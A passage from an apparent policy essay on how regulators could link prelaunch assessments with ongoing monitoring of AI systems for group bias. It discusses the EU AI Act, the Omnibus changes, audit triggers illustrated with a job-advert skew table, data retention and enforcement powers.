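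For general-purpose models, Raman and colleagues prefer duties to disclose and evaluate, though they concede that transparency does not guarantee accountability. In a narrow use such as hiring, an employer can count selections, so a regulator can reasonably set a minimum ratio between groups' selection rates and investigate when an employer falls below it, without treating every low ratio as unlawful.

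Businesses object to the cost and delay. The European Union partly agreed, and postponed the high-risk rules after finding that late standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected. A small developer may have to spend money on lawyers instead of better tests, and patients miss out when a useful medical tool arrives a year late. But postponement also harms people who may never learn that a biased system assessed them. One compromise is to scale the duties to the number of decisions a system makes and the harm each could do.

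Privacy is harder to reconcile with monitoring, because records of people's ethnicity could leak or be used for other purposes. Strict limits on access reduce this risk but make it harder for outsiders to check the company's calculations.

### How a combined system could work

A regulator can link the two kinds of check by making the prelaunch assessment settle how the developer will monitor the system later. The AI Act already does part of this by including the monitoring plan in the technical documentation that the developer must complete before sale. But the Omnibus removed the Commission's power to impose a single template, so the template the Commission publishes next year will be voluntary. Companies can therefore adapt the plan to their products, but some may leave out comparisons between groups.

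A useful plan would name the groups and the measure, state the result at launch and say what change will lead to a new audit. The choice of trigger makes a large difference. In the job advert example, with monthly retraining and exact measurements, different rules would catch the growing skew at these times:

| Rule | Skew caught after | Men's share of showings by then |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly audit, ratio below 0.80 | 24 months | 59.7% |
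| Monthly check, ratio below 0.80 | 19 months | 56.1% |
| Monthly check, ratio below 0.90 | 11 months | 52.9% |
| Monthly check, ratio 0.05 below launch | 9 months | 52.4% |

A rise of only 1.4 percentage points in men's share triggers the last rule, so the website would have to count many showings. With 100,000 a month, chance typically moves the share by about 0.16 points, which is small enough for the rule to work. A site that counted only 1,000 would need a slower rule or a cumulative one. The trigger should start an investigation, since a change in the audience could have a harmless cause.

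Under current laws, it is mostly changes to the software that trigger new obligations. The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, unless the developer described the change in advance. The FDA's change control plans work similarly. Colorado requires developers to give notice of material updates. Neither trigger would clearly cover twelve small retrainings that each barely affect the results, or a change in users while the software stays the same. A regulator could close both gaps by adding a trigger based on how much the system's results have changed since launch.

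The launch results also have to be kept long enough for someone to use them. The AI Act requires developers to keep technical documentation for ten years, but a system's automatic logs for only a minimum of six months. By the time a slow skew becomes noticeable, a company could lawfully have deleted the logs from launch. The developer should therefore put the launch results in the documentation, along with the test cases and the version number. Ideally it would also keep a working copy of the launch version, so that an auditor could run it and the current version on the same cases.

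Trials on real people before sale can supply part of this baseline. The AI Act allows such trials for high-risk systems, normally for up to six months, and the Omnibus extended this permission to products such as medical devices. Six months would be too short to reveal the slow skew in the advert example, so a trial cannot replace later monitoring.

The Omnibus makes it easier to measure bias between groups. EU data protection law places special restrictions on the use of data about ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. The new Article 4a lets developers and deployers use the restricted data to find and correct bias when no other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would do. They must restrict access, keep the data from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

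These safeguards are sensible, but they complicate long-term comparison. A company cannot keep everyone's ethnicity for ten years in case a skew appears. It could delete the individual records and keep totals, such as how many people in each group applied and how many it selected. An outside auditor might have to send the company a program that runs on its data and returns only totals. Article 4a also allows most deployers to look for bias but doesn't require it, so it won't make a reluctant company check.

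Outsiders need access because companies may choose measures that suit them. The Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks. A researcher could use that data to compare the audiences for thousands of real job adverts, whereas Ali and colleagues had to buy their own adverts. For other high-risk systems, public bodies that protect fundamental rights will be able to obtain documents through the national authority. An equality body could then compare a tool's results at launch with its latest ones, if the developer had recorded both.

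Finally, someone must be able to order a correction. New York's hiring law does not let the city order one because of a low ratio, and the Dutch ruling against Meta was not binding. The European Union has given stronger powers to its AI Office, which supervises AI built into the largest platforms and many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The office can demand access to a system, order a company to preserve data, inspect its premises and appoint independent experts. If it finds a breach, it can order the company to comply by a deadline and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover.

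The AI Office would have to show that the company had broken a rule before using those powers against a biased system, and the Act sets no numerical limit on bias. A limit in the company's own monitoring plan would make a breach easier to prove, but the company could choose a very lenient one. No outside body has to review the plan for a hiring tool before the tool is sold. A regulator could set a minimum standard for each use, publish the plans and check a sample of them. When it orders a correction, it could require the company to repeat the launch test and continue the group comparisons long enough to show that the skew has not returned.
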